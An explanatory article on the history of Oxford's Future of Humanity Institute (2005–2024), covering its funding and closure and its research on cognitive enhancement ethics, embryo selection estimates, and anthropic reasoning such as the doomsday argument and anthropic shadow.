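# The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford: its research, 2005–2024, and what it left behind

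## What was the Future of Humanity Institute?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied large questions about humanity's prospects, such as what could end civilisation, which future technologies would matter most, how good the far future could be, and how to reason well about such questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it on 16 April 2024. It was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, although it came to employ many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its subjects ranged from drugs that sharpen memory to pandemics, superintelligent machines and the settlement of other galaxies. Several had almost no academic standing when FHI took them up.

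Most of the institute's internal history comes from two accounts, and the university has said very little. Sandberg wrote the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), after about eighteen years on its staff, and he warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The journalist Tom Ough interviewed former staff for *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025), which gives more space to the critics.

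### Four terms

FHI's central term, "existential risk", predates the institute. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined it as a risk that, if it came about, would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically cut its potential. An engineered virus could do the first by killing every human being. The definition also covers outcomes short of extinction, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even if billions of people were still alive. Bostrom was at Yale when the paper came out, and its first version dates from 2001, four years before FHI opened.

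A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers. A conventional world war would qualify because it would kill millions of people, even though the survivors could rebuild. Human extinction falls under both terms.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A vaccine project with a one in a hundred chance of saving a million lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000 lives. By this measure it is better than a project that is certain to save 5,000. Much of FHI's work relied on the same reasoning, because a small probability multiplied by an enormous stake can still be large. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argued that on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential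 risk have enormous expected value.

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. It could, for example, outdo the best scientists, generals and negotiators at their own work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it is good at only one thing.

### A gift and four salaries

James Martin made his money in information technology and wrote more than a hundred books, many of them about the future of technology. In 2005 he gave Oxford over £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. It paid for the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which housed interdisciplinary institutes. A small part of the money went to FHI, enough to fund a few people for three years.

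Bostrom had come to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow by 2003. He heard from Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin meant to fund research on the future, and he put his case to the university's development office. According to FHI legend, the university then sat Bostrom next to Martin at a donors' dinner, and that settled the funding, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point. FHI was an unlikely choice for funding. As Sandberg points out, academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious disciplinary home, and FHI began with none of these. Martin liked it because he thought this century was "make or break", and he kept arguing for FHI whenever he visited Oxford. Within the School, FHI's job was to look out for long-term, overarching problems while the other institutes dealt with more specific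 ones.

Bostrom had studied philosophy, physics and computational neuroscience, and he looked for people of similar breadth. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist from Stockholm, joined in January 2006. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, was another early recruit. Ord later co-founded Giving What We Can, a charity whose members give a tenth of their earnings to charities they judge effective. He also became one of the founders of effective altruism, a movement and research field that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Eric Drexler was an engineer already famous for his writing on nanotechnology. Stuart Armstrong arrived in 2011 to do technical work on AI safety. According to Ough, Bostrom sorted vague ideas into categories, Ord put numbers on everything, and Drexler started from a blueprint. Sandberg, Ord and Drexler all stayed until the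 institute closed.

### From enhancement to AI

For roughly its first five years, FHI worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement, meaning the use of drugs, genetics or devices to improve people's abilities. The European Union paid for much of this work through a project called ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008. FHI worked on the project with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, and the two groups shared offices in Littlegate House in central Oxford. At the time, FHI had a director and three salaried researchers.

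Sandberg counts 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters and 5 books from the small team between November 2005 and July 2007, and he concedes that the team did some of this work to satisfy grants. The team also worked on subjects that would outlast its research on enhancement. In November 2006 FHI helped start the group blog *Overcoming Bias*, which later gave rise to the forum LessWrong. A 2007 workshop on copying brains into software led to a technical roadmap the next year. Also in 2008, FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom co-edited the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

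By 2010 the staff had come to think that enhancement would have little effect in the coming years compared with catastrophic risks and artificial intelligence. Bostrom had started a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). An early manuscript circulated among attendees at FHI's first conference explicitly about AI, in January 2011. FHI hired Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers.

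FHI's focus shifted to AI gradually. A sister programme on the impacts of future technology also began in 2011. It produced Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation, which Sandberg calls widely cited and misunderstood. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and became its first executive director.

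FHI grew fastest after 2014, when the success of Bostrom's book brought in new donors. It set up a biosecurity team, and in 2017 the political scientist Allan Dafoe joined to start a programme on AI governance, the study and design of the rules, institutions and norms that shape how AI is developed and used. In 2018 FHI started a Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two years at the institute, and also introduced scholarships for doctoral students from across the university. Just before the pandemic it had around 40 staff, ten times its early size, as well as interns, summer fellows and visitors. Sandberg dates "maximal density" in Littlegate House to October 2019, when there were desks in every conceivable space.

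In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring and raising money. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and says it was occasionally lifted through negotiation. Researchers on fixed-term contracts left, and FHI could seldom replace them. The AI governance programme, by then the largest team, left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level. FHI still started new lines of work in these years, including a programme on digital minds, but it now worked from new offices at Trajan House, which its senior staff visited less and less.

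### Who paid, and for what

These are the largest grants in Sandberg's account, with the purpose of each:

| Funder | Amount | When | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School | £1.3m | 2006–2012 | Founding grant and extensions |
| Oxford Martin School | £1.2m | 2012–2014 | Long-range technological change |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m | 2013–2016 | Systemic risk in insurance |
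| European Research Council (ERC) | €2m | mid-2010s | Decisions under radical uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | 2017 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3m | 2018 | AI risk, biosecurity, macrostrategy |

On its web page *The Future of Humanity Institute*, the School gives 2012 as the end of its direct funding, presumably because the second round went through a separate programme.

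Sandberg estimates that up to 2016 the Martin School supplied 60% of FHI's funding, Amlin 20% and private donors the other 20%. Together they gave a little over £4 million in eleven years. FHI's full funding was higher, because that figure does not include the EU's enhancement money or the $1.8 million that FHI researchers won in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the same risks. The 2018 award was about three times as large as the £4 million.

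FHI's early funding was tied to particular subjects. ENHANCE required reports on cognitive enhancement. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers who rely on the same few imperfect catastrophe models might fail together. FHI produced a scoring system for that risk in 2015, but Sandberg says the project "was not a natural fit". He also quotes an older complaint that the lack of unrestricted funds forced FHI to "chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work as a result. Hiring suffered from the same pressure, because faculty members from outside FHI sat on the appointment panels and candidates had to make sense to them. Unrestricted funding removes much of this pressure. A director can hire someone for a topic no grant committee has heard of, and can drop the topic later if it turns out to matter less than expected.

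The 2017 grant from Open Philanthropy shows how this worked in practice. Open Philanthropy was the grant-making organisation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and took its approach from effective altruism. Its *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) describes an institute that took in and spent about £1 million a year, with most of the income coming from academic grants that were "lumpy and hard to predict". Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £1,620,452, of which £1 million was to go into reserves. This would raise FHI's unrestricted funds from about £327,000 to £1.327 million, a little over a year's costs. FHI could then offer somebody a job before it knew whether a pending grant would come through, and could promise to keep researchers on between grants. Most of the remainder was for new junior staff.

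Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — Work on Global Catastrophic Risks* lists the 2018 money as a series of awards of up to £13,428,434 over three years, part of it conditional on successful hiring. The awards covered AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy, the study of how present actions connect to humanity's long-term outcomes. The largest were for a training programme under the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt and for staff in biosecurity and AI governance. The money was therefore less free than Sandberg's phrase "generous and unrestricted funding" suggests, but he is mostly right, because FHI had chosen all of these subjects and they are broad enough to leave a researcher plenty of room. The hiring condition was the more serious restriction. The donation was the largest in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy up to then, and FHI never spent much of it, because the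 faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and then froze them.

### The closure

In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed the following April. In its closing statement, FHI cited "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg writes of "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and describes one small grant that took 308 emails to reach FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Some former staff put much of the blame on FHI. Ough quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as writing that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", and reports that Cotton-Barratt, when he resigned in 2021, told Bostrom by letter that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. In 2023 the university also suspended Bostrom over a racist email he had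 written in 1996 and had just published with an apology; it concluded that he did not hold racist views. Bostrom says the university told him that the email played no part in the closure and that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI. Publicly, Oxford said only that it regularly reviews its research structures, that it had decided after such a review to close the institute, and that it recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field". The faculty has stayed silent, so outsiders cannot apportion the blame with much confidence. The Global Priorities Institute, a comparable group with more conventional academic habits, outlasted FHI in the same faculty, which suggests that Oxford's philosophers were not simply unwilling to house this kind of research.

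## What did the early work on human enhancement argue?

FHI's first researchers argued that safely raising human intelligence would probably do more good than harm, and that much of the opposition came from a bias in favour of whatever already exists. They also studied which improvements human biology allows, and later how large one of them could be. Most of this work was on cognitive enhancement, which means improving abilities such as memory, attention and reasoning beyond their normal healthy level.

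FHI started with cognitive enhancement partly because of EU funding. The subject was Oxford's share of ENHANCE, which Sandberg calls FHI's first major project. Philosophers were also already debating enhancement in journals, so FHI could publish on it without first creating a field. The subject was also relevant to catastrophes. Bostrom and Ord (2006) argued in *The Reversal Test* that a more intelligent population would be better at stopping pandemics and at noticing threats that nobody yet understands. On this view, reducing risk could be a strong reason to develop enhancements quickly.

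### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord asked whether a method of raising intelligence would have good long-term consequences on balance, assuming it was medically safe and affordable. They left open whether enhancement might be wrong for some other reason, such as a duty that holds whatever the consequences.

Nobody can calculate the consequences of a change like this, so people fall back on intuition, which tends to favour the status quo. In one study that Bostrom and Ord cite, economists asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with a reliable supply, 60.2% preferred the service they had, and only 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3% preferred to keep it, and only 5.8% wanted the reliable one. It is hard to believe that both groups happened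 to have the service that suited them.

The reversal test is a way of detecting the same bias in ethics:

1. Somebody believes that raising a trait, such as intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would be bad too.
3. If so, this person must think that the present level is a local optimum, meaning a point from which a small move in either direction makes things worse. Ask for a reason to believe this.
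4. If no good reason turns up, suspect status quo bias.

A trait like intelligence can take a wide range of values, and only a few of them are local optima, so it would be quite a coincidence if humans were already at one. The reversal test therefore shifts the burden of proof to the critic, who can sometimes meet it. For example, making everybody four inches taller would have no obvious benefit, and people would have to adapt their clothes, buildings and vehicles. Bostrom and Ord accept that as a reason to leave height alone. They also note that the test is less decisive for very large changes, because a wide interval is more likely to contain an optimum.

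They then add a second version, the double reversal test. In their example, a chemical that causes mild brain damage has entered the water supply, and nobody can remove it. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Surely people should use it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear, and if people do nothing, they will become cleverer than they were before the accident. The question is whether they should poison the water again to keep their intelligence at its current level.

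Bostrom and Ord think adding the poison would be absurd. But a population that declines to add it ends up in the same position as one that enhanced itself without any accident, so anyone content with the first outcome has a strong reason to be content with the second. The example separates two meanings of "status quo", the present level of a trait and whatever happens if nobody intervenes.

### Costs, risks and fairness

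A critic could agree that present intelligence isn't ideal but still object that changing it would be too disruptive, which is roughly why the United States keeps its old units of measurement. Schools might have to rewrite their curricula, and parents of ordinary ability would be raising unusually clever children. Bostrom and Ord answer that society would go through the disruption once and benefit permanently. The double reversal test supports their answer, because the population recovering from the poison would face much the same disruption, and hardly anybody would keep the water poisoned to avoid it.

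Their answer on risk is weaker. They say that unforeseen consequences can be good as well as bad, and imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus* debating whether to acquire modern human intelligence. The tribe could never have foreseen literature or humour. That is fair, but they also list the worry that cleverer people would be better at inventing destructive weapons, and they assert rather than show that the protective effects would be larger. The water example doesn't settle the matter, because people may refuse to add poison on the grounds that poisoning people is wrong. If so, their refusal is little evidence about whether higher intelligence would have good consequences.

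Bostrom and Ord also address the concern that enhancement would be unfair if only the wealthy could buy it. They apply the test to the wealthy alone: would the world be better if rich people suffered slight brain damage? Few critics would say yes. They also ask whether it would have been better, when only elites had access to education, if nobody had learned to read. In a footnote they concede that the argument has a limit. For a person of average welfare, any change up or down makes society less equal, so the present level is a local optimum with respect to equality. They add that a government could supply the enhancement cheaply through public health care, which would be better than either a ban or an unregulated market.

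### Could anyone improve on evolution?

The reversal test assumes that a safe method of enhancement exists. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) consider when we should expect to find one. They concede that doctors often do harm even when they are only trying to repair the body, and that the brain is far more complex than anything engineers have built. They therefore ask of any proposed enhancement why, if it would be an improvement, we have not already evolved to be that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and they accept three kinds of answer.

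**Changed trade-offs.** The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns. When food was scarce, a brain that used more energy could have been a serious handicap. Food is now plentiful in rich countries, so a treatment that gave people more mental energy but made them burn more calories might have no real downside.

**Different values.** Natural selection favours traits that help people survive and leave descendants, but people also want other things. For example, a drug might make people more compassionate. An unusually compassionate hunter-gatherer might have spared enemies who later attacked again, but the same disposition could still be good for society as a whole.

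**Evolutionary limits.** Early humans would probably have been better off without an appendix, since appendicitis is life-threatening without surgery. But a smaller appendix is more prone to appendicitis than a large one, so natural selection could not eliminate it gradually, while a surgeon can remove it in one operation.

A good answer to the challenge removes one reason to expect failure, but the treatment may still have side effects. If nobody can think of a way a change would have hurt our ancestors, it probably has an important effect that nobody has understood. Bostrom and Sandberg are similarly wary of drugs that reduce sleep, because sleep has functions beyond saving energy. The heuristic is more useful in practice than the reversal test because it can separate promising treatments from doubtful ones. Its weakness is that stories about the evolutionary past, including the one about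 compassion, are easy to invent and hard to check.

### How much could embryo selection add?

In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much selecting among IVF embryos could raise intelligence. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs and can test a few cells from each embryo. Intelligence depends on a very large number of genetic variants with tiny effects, and a polygenic score adds up these effects to predict it. Parents could then choose to have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

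The expected gain is the spread of predicted IQ among the embryos, σ, multiplied by k, the number of standard deviations by which the best of *n* random draws beats the average on a bell curve. Shulman and Bostrom took σ to be 7.5 points. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), which reproduces their table, describes this as a conservative figure for siblings and says that the table came from a simulation of ten million couples. For ten embryos k is 1.54, so the gain is 1.54 × 7.5, or 11.5 points over an embryo picked at random. The same formula gives the other values here:

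| Embryos | k | Gain in IQ points, σ = 7.5 | Gain in IQ points, σ = 3.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 6.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 12.9 |

Returns diminish quickly. Going from ten embryos to a hundred adds about 7 points in the third column, and the next 900 add fewer than 6.

The main weakness is the value of σ, because 7.5 assumes that the score captures essentially all of the heritable difference between siblings, and real scores capture much less. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online analysis that extends Shulman and Bostrom's work, the best of ten embryos gains at most 9 points even with a perfect reading of common genetic variants, and about 3 with the best score of 2016. Some embryos also don't survive freezing or fail to implant during IVF. With loss rates from two groups of real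 patients, the gain fell to 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other.

Geneticists published a more direct check in 2019. They took genome sequences from real people, some actual couples and some paired artificially, and simulated ten embryos for each pair (Medical Xpress, 2019). The top-scoring embryo was only about 2.5 IQ points above the average one. The team doubted that current genetic knowledge could substantially increase IQ.

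Companies were nonetheless selling such predictions by 2025. *How to Make Superbabies*, an advocate's account, says Heliospect was the first to offer selection specifically for enhancement and puts the gain at 3 to 7 IQ points, depending mostly on the number of embryos. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports a gain of 6 to 9 points with a predictor from a newer company, Herasight. Herasight accused a competitor, Nucleus, of selling misleading and unreliable predictions.

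The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical simulation, puts the maximum gain from ten embryos lower, at about 6 IQ points. It assumes that the kind of genetic differences found between siblings account for 14% of the variation in IQ, which gives the σ of 3.97 in the last column. On that assumption, a couple would need about fifty embryos to gain 9 points, while the typical IVF patient has around five. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how much of the variation a score can capture. The first baby screened this way was born in 2020, so nobody can yet compare the predictions with adult test results.

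Shulman and Bostrom saw much more potential in a second method, iterated embryo selection. Scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into sperm and eggs, cross these to make new embryos and repeat, fitting many generations of selection into a few years. The idea is older than their paper. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI where Shulman had been a research fellow, first described it in 2009, according to MIRI's *New Paper* (2013). The main obstacle is that deriving human sperm and eggs from stem cells is still very difficult, according to the reference page *Iterated embryo selection*. The children would also be less closely related to their parents than usual. Public support is low too. Between 13% and 28% of people approved of embryo testing for intelligence in different surveys, although Shulman and Bostrom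 point out that IVF was similarly unpopular until the first IVF baby was born in 1978.

### The case against

Critics whom FHI researchers called bioconservatives raised several distinct objections. The bioethicist Søren Holm argued that the benefits of intelligence are largely a matter of status, so nobody would benefit if everyone became more intelligent, and that intelligence seems to have no link to happiness. This is an argument about consequences, and the reversal test answers it fairly well. Some benefits of intelligence don't depend on status, since a cure for a disease is just as valuable when everyone is clever enough to have found it.

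The test is also a problem for the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government. In 2003 the Council, then chaired by Leon Kass, listed problems with much longer lives, said it would not want shorter ones either, and denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord reasonably complain that it then dropped the subject.

Michael Sandel thinks parents should be "open to the unbidden", accepting a child as a gift, and that choosing a child's traits turns the child into a project. Bostrom and Ord concede that this view may pass their test, since Sandel would like parents to exert less control than they already do. Jürgen Habermas objects to the power that the living would gain over the unborn. He argues that children can dispute and reject their upbringing, but not a genome that somebody else selected. Bostrom and Ord had set aside objections that don't depend on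 consequences, so their argument leaves much of his objection unanswered.

The disability scholar Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist who was blind, argued that selecting against a trait lets one characteristic stand for a whole future person, and that much of the hardship in disabled people's lives comes from how society treats them. The water example doesn't answer this argument, because the poison takes an ability away from people who had built their lives around it, which harms them even if somebody born with less of the ability could live equally well. The reversal test is therefore more convincing for an adult who chooses a safe treatment than for parents who choose between possible children.

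Iterated selection makes all of these worries more serious. In an abstract that appears in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow calls it "in vitro eugenics", the deliberate breeding of human beings in the laboratory. Other critics later made the charge of eugenics against longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority.

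### Why FHI moved on

FHI moved on from enhancement for reasons other than these objections. By 2010 the subject had plenty of academic and public interest without FHI, and Sandberg says the institute usually started work on neglected topics and dropped them once others had taken them up. Its staff also judged that enhancement would matter less than AI in the coming years, and Shulman and Bostrom's later paper supports that judgement. They expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over fifty years. A child selected as an embryo needs more than twenty years to become a scientist, and few children are born through IVF.

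Some of the work continued on a smaller scale. Sandberg kept publishing on the ethics of neuroscience, and in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) updated the evolutionary heuristic for a handbook of bioethics.

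## How can survivors estimate risks that would have killed them?

FHI's researchers first argued that survivors should distrust their own history. People can only look back on a past that left somebody alive, so the worst disasters may seem rarer than they are. Later critics argued that correcting for this is mostly unnecessary, because long survival is itself good evidence that the danger is low. The work's most useful result is an upper limit of about 1 in 14,000 a year on the risk of human extinction from natural causes, which holds on either view.

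Someone who fishes in a pond using a net with six-inch holes will catch only fish longer than six inches. The catch is no evidence that the pond lacks small fish, because they would have slipped through. An observation selection effect is a similar bias that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. For example, everyone who has ever looked around has been on a planet that can support life, but it would be a mistake to infer that most planets can. Anthropic reasoning corrects for such effects, or draws conclusions from one's own existence. Bostrom published a book about it, *Anthropic Bias*, in 2002, three years before FHI opened.

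### Two rival assumptions

Bostrom's book discusses two rules for this kind of reasoning. Under the self-sampling assumption, people give each possible world its ordinary probability and treat themselves as a random pick from the observers in that world. Under the self-indication assumption, they treat themselves as a random pick from all the observers who might exist, so worlds with more observers become more probable. Bostrom used the term "self-indication assumption" slightly differently, but this is now its usual meaning.

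The rules give different answers to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, which Armstrong (2011) uses to compare them in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Researchers toss a fair coin and put Beauty to sleep on Sunday. They wake her on Monday, then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed heads, they never wake her again. If it landed tails, they erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes up, she doesn't know which day it is. How probable should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

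The self-sampling answer is 1/2, because Beauty always knew she would wake up and has learned nothing new. The self-indication answer is 1/3, because only one of the three equally likely awakenings follows heads. Each answer has a drawback. If Beauty then learns that it is Monday, under self-sampling she must raise the probability of heads to 2/3, which is odd for a fair coin. Under self-indication she raises it to 1/2, but only because she had already lowered it to 1/3 just by waking up.

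Whether the doomsday argument works depends on the same disagreement. Armstrong traces the argument to a 1983 paper by Brandon Carter and W. H. McCrea, and Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) gives a simple version. Suppose that either a billion or a trillion humans will ever live, with equal probability, and that you learn you are human number 45,639,104. Under self-sampling, your chance of having exactly that number is one in a billion if humanity is small and one in a trillion if it is large, so the odds are 1,000 to 1 that humanity will end early. Under self-indication, you start with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the large population, because it contains more people you could have been. Learning your number then favours the small population by the same factor, which leaves even odds.

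Self-indication avoids the doomsday conclusion but leads to another strange one. Bostrom imagined a "presumptuous philosopher" who hears that the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. Physicists are about to run an experiment to find out, but the philosopher is already almost certain of the larger number and would remain so even if the experiment pointed to the smaller one. The weakness of self-sampling is that its answer depends on the reference class, the group from which people imagine themselves drawn. Bostrom rejected the doomsday argument because it works only with a very inclusive class. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the argument and puts the annual risk of global catastrophe above 0.2%. It argues that having several possible reference classes does no harm if people choose among them without bias, but Bostrom's objection calls that claim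 into question.

### What to do instead of what to believe

Armstrong proposed setting the probability aside and asking what Beauty should do. Each time she wakes up, somebody offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should she pay for it?

She can settle this on Sunday, using only the ordinary probability of 1/2. She knows that she will make the same choice every time she wakes up, because she cannot tell the awakenings apart. If the price is *x* pounds, the best policy depends on what she cares about:

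- **Total winnings.** After tails she buys two coupons, so her expected gain is ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, or 1 − 1.5*x*. She should buy at any price below 67p.
- **Average winnings per awakening.** Her expected gain is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, or 0.5 − *x*. She should buy at any price below 50p.

The first Beauty bets as if the probability of heads were 1/3, and the second as if it were 1/2, without either having to choose between the two assumptions. Armstrong calls this approach anthropic decision theory. It also covers people who are not exact copies of each other, who treat their decisions as linked whenever believing in the link would make it true. Armstrong presents the theory as a special case of updateless decision theory, an existing and more general approach.

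Armstrong then applies it to the doomsday argument. He compares two coupons with the same chance of paying £1, one if humanity survives and grows large, the other if some unrelated event happens. Somebody who wants to raise average welfare will prefer the second, because £1 adds more to the average when there are fewer people. This preference comes entirely from caring about averages, though it looks like a fear of extinction, and somebody who cares about total welfare doesn't have it. Armstrong concludes that the doomsday argument gives nobody a reason to fear extinction more than the ordinary evidence warrants.

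Some philosophers still think that bets can show which probability is right. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) considers bets whose payoffs add up, and a Beauty who looks only at what her own choice causes. She always maximises her expected payout if she believes 1/3, but not always if she believes 1/2. Armstrong had a good reply to earlier arguments of this type, that they make an unstated assumption about how much Beauty values money won on her other awakenings. His theory is less help with natural disasters because it needs the ordinary probabilities as an input, so a geologist can't use it to work out how often supervolcanoes erupt.

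### A limit from the age of the Earth

One of FHI's first papers was about disasters that would leave nobody to record them. Physicists had considered whether a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. The collider might also set off vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. Piet Hut and Martin Rees had offered a reassuring argument in 1983. Cosmic rays cause far more energetic collisions than any accelerator, and the Earth and Moon have survived them for about 4.5 billion years.

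In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued that Earth's survival doesn't show that planet-destroying disasters are rare, because observers always find that their own planet has survived. They looked instead at objects whose destruction need not have harmed us. The other planets of the solar system and many stars more than ten billion years old still exist, which limits how likely disasters from black holes and strangelets can be. This evidence doesn't limit the likelihood of vacuum decay, because nobody could see it destroy a distant region before it reached them too.

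For vacuum decay they used the date at which the Earth formed:

1. Suppose that disasters sterilise any given region of space at random, once every τ years on average. The chance that a region is still intact at time *t* is then e^(−*t*/τ).
2. If τ is short, planets that form late rarely last long enough to produce observers. Almost all observers will live on planets that formed early.
3. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.
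4. Multiply an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date by the chance of survival. This gives the dates that observers should expect to find.

If τ were under 2.5 billion years, fewer than 5% of observers would find that their planet had formed as late as ours. If it were under 1.1 billion years, fewer than 0.1% would. These figures don't depend on how long observers take to evolve, which nobody knows, because the wait lowers the chance of survival by the same factor for early and late planets.

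Tegmark and Bostrom concluded, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters happen less than about once in a billion years. Dangerous collisions are at least a thousand times more frequent in nature than in accelerators, according to a Brookhaven safety report. On that assumption, the risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion per year. The estimates of planet formation could be wrong by about 20%, but the limit is so low that an error of that size would matter little.

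### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom extended the worry to disasters that might or might not kill everyone, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, had already published a simple model of the effect in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happens in some period, and Q the probability that humans survive it if it does. There are two ways for humans to be alive afterwards. Either there was no catastrophe, with probability 1 − P, or there was one and they survived, with probability PQ. The share of survivors who will find a catastrophe in their past is therefore:

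PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of striking a planet (P = 0.5) and a 10% chance of leaving survivors (Q = 0.1), then out of a thousand planets, 500 have no catastrophe and another 50 have one that somebody survives. Of the 550 planets that still have inhabitants, 50 have a catastrophe on record, or about 9%. The true rate was 50%, 5.5 times as high. Ćirković and colleagues call this ratio the overconfidence parameter, and it grows without limit as Q approaches zero. They concluded that history should give us "no confidence" about events that would certainly wipe us out. They therefore rejected Hut and Rees's argument, and criticised a safety study for the Large Hadron Collider for repeating it.

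The "shadow" is the part of the past that nobody could have observed. An asteroid 100 kilometres wide can't have hit the Earth in the last million years, because we would not be here if one had. Ćirković and colleagues apply their warning only to hazards that could have killed our ancestors, that are still quite uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. Estimates of the risk of a star or black hole passing close to the Earth are largely free of the bias, because astronomers can make them by looking at the rest of the galaxy.

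### Is the correction needed?

The formula correctly gives the record that survivors will find when the danger is known, but a geologist has the opposite problem of estimating the danger from the record. Toby Crisford made this criticism in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024), written at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, gives the fullest academic version.

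An example with numbers makes the mistake easier to see. Suppose that a supervolcano erupts in either 1 in 2 periods or 1 in 11, that both rates are equally likely beforehand, and that humans survive each eruption with probability 0.1. The table follows a million imaginary histories at each rate for eleven periods:

| | Rate of 1 in 2 | Rate of 1 in 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Histories with survivors at the end | 1,400 | 391,000 |
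| Of these, histories with exactly one eruption | 540 | 38,600 |
| Share of surviving histories with exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% |

If survivors find one eruption in their eleven periods, they should believe the rate they observe, 1 in 11, and not apply the 5.5-fold correction, which would raise it to 1 in 2. The last row shows that this record is more typical of survivors at the higher rate. But hardly anyone survives at that rate, so a record of one eruption comes from the lower rate about 72 times as often.

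The odds would also be 72 to 1 if eruptions never killed anybody. After *k* eruptions, the chance that none was fatal is Q^*k*, whatever P is, so this factor cancels when people compare different values of P. The general formula in *Anthropic Shadow* contains the same factor, so the paper's own mathematics doesn't support the correction. Thomas calls the error a kind of base-rate neglect. Ćirković and colleagues accounted for survivors tending to see fewer catastrophes in their past, but not for how unlikely survival would have been if the danger were high.

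A commenter on Crisford's post replied that existence is special because nobody can observe that they don't exist. Crisford responded with a hypothetical game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If you could learn nothing from surviving, you should be indifferent about switching guns for a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about one time in a thousand. The commenter later withdrew the argument.

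Thomas answers the same reply by imagining a Martian who studies the Earth's history from a planet with no volcanoes of this kind. She could have discovered that the Earth was dead, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect her, and she should trust the observed rate of eruptions. An Earthling can know everything she knows about eruptions. Being on Earth rather than Mars is the only difference between them and is no evidence about volcanoes, so the Earthling should trust the observed rate too.

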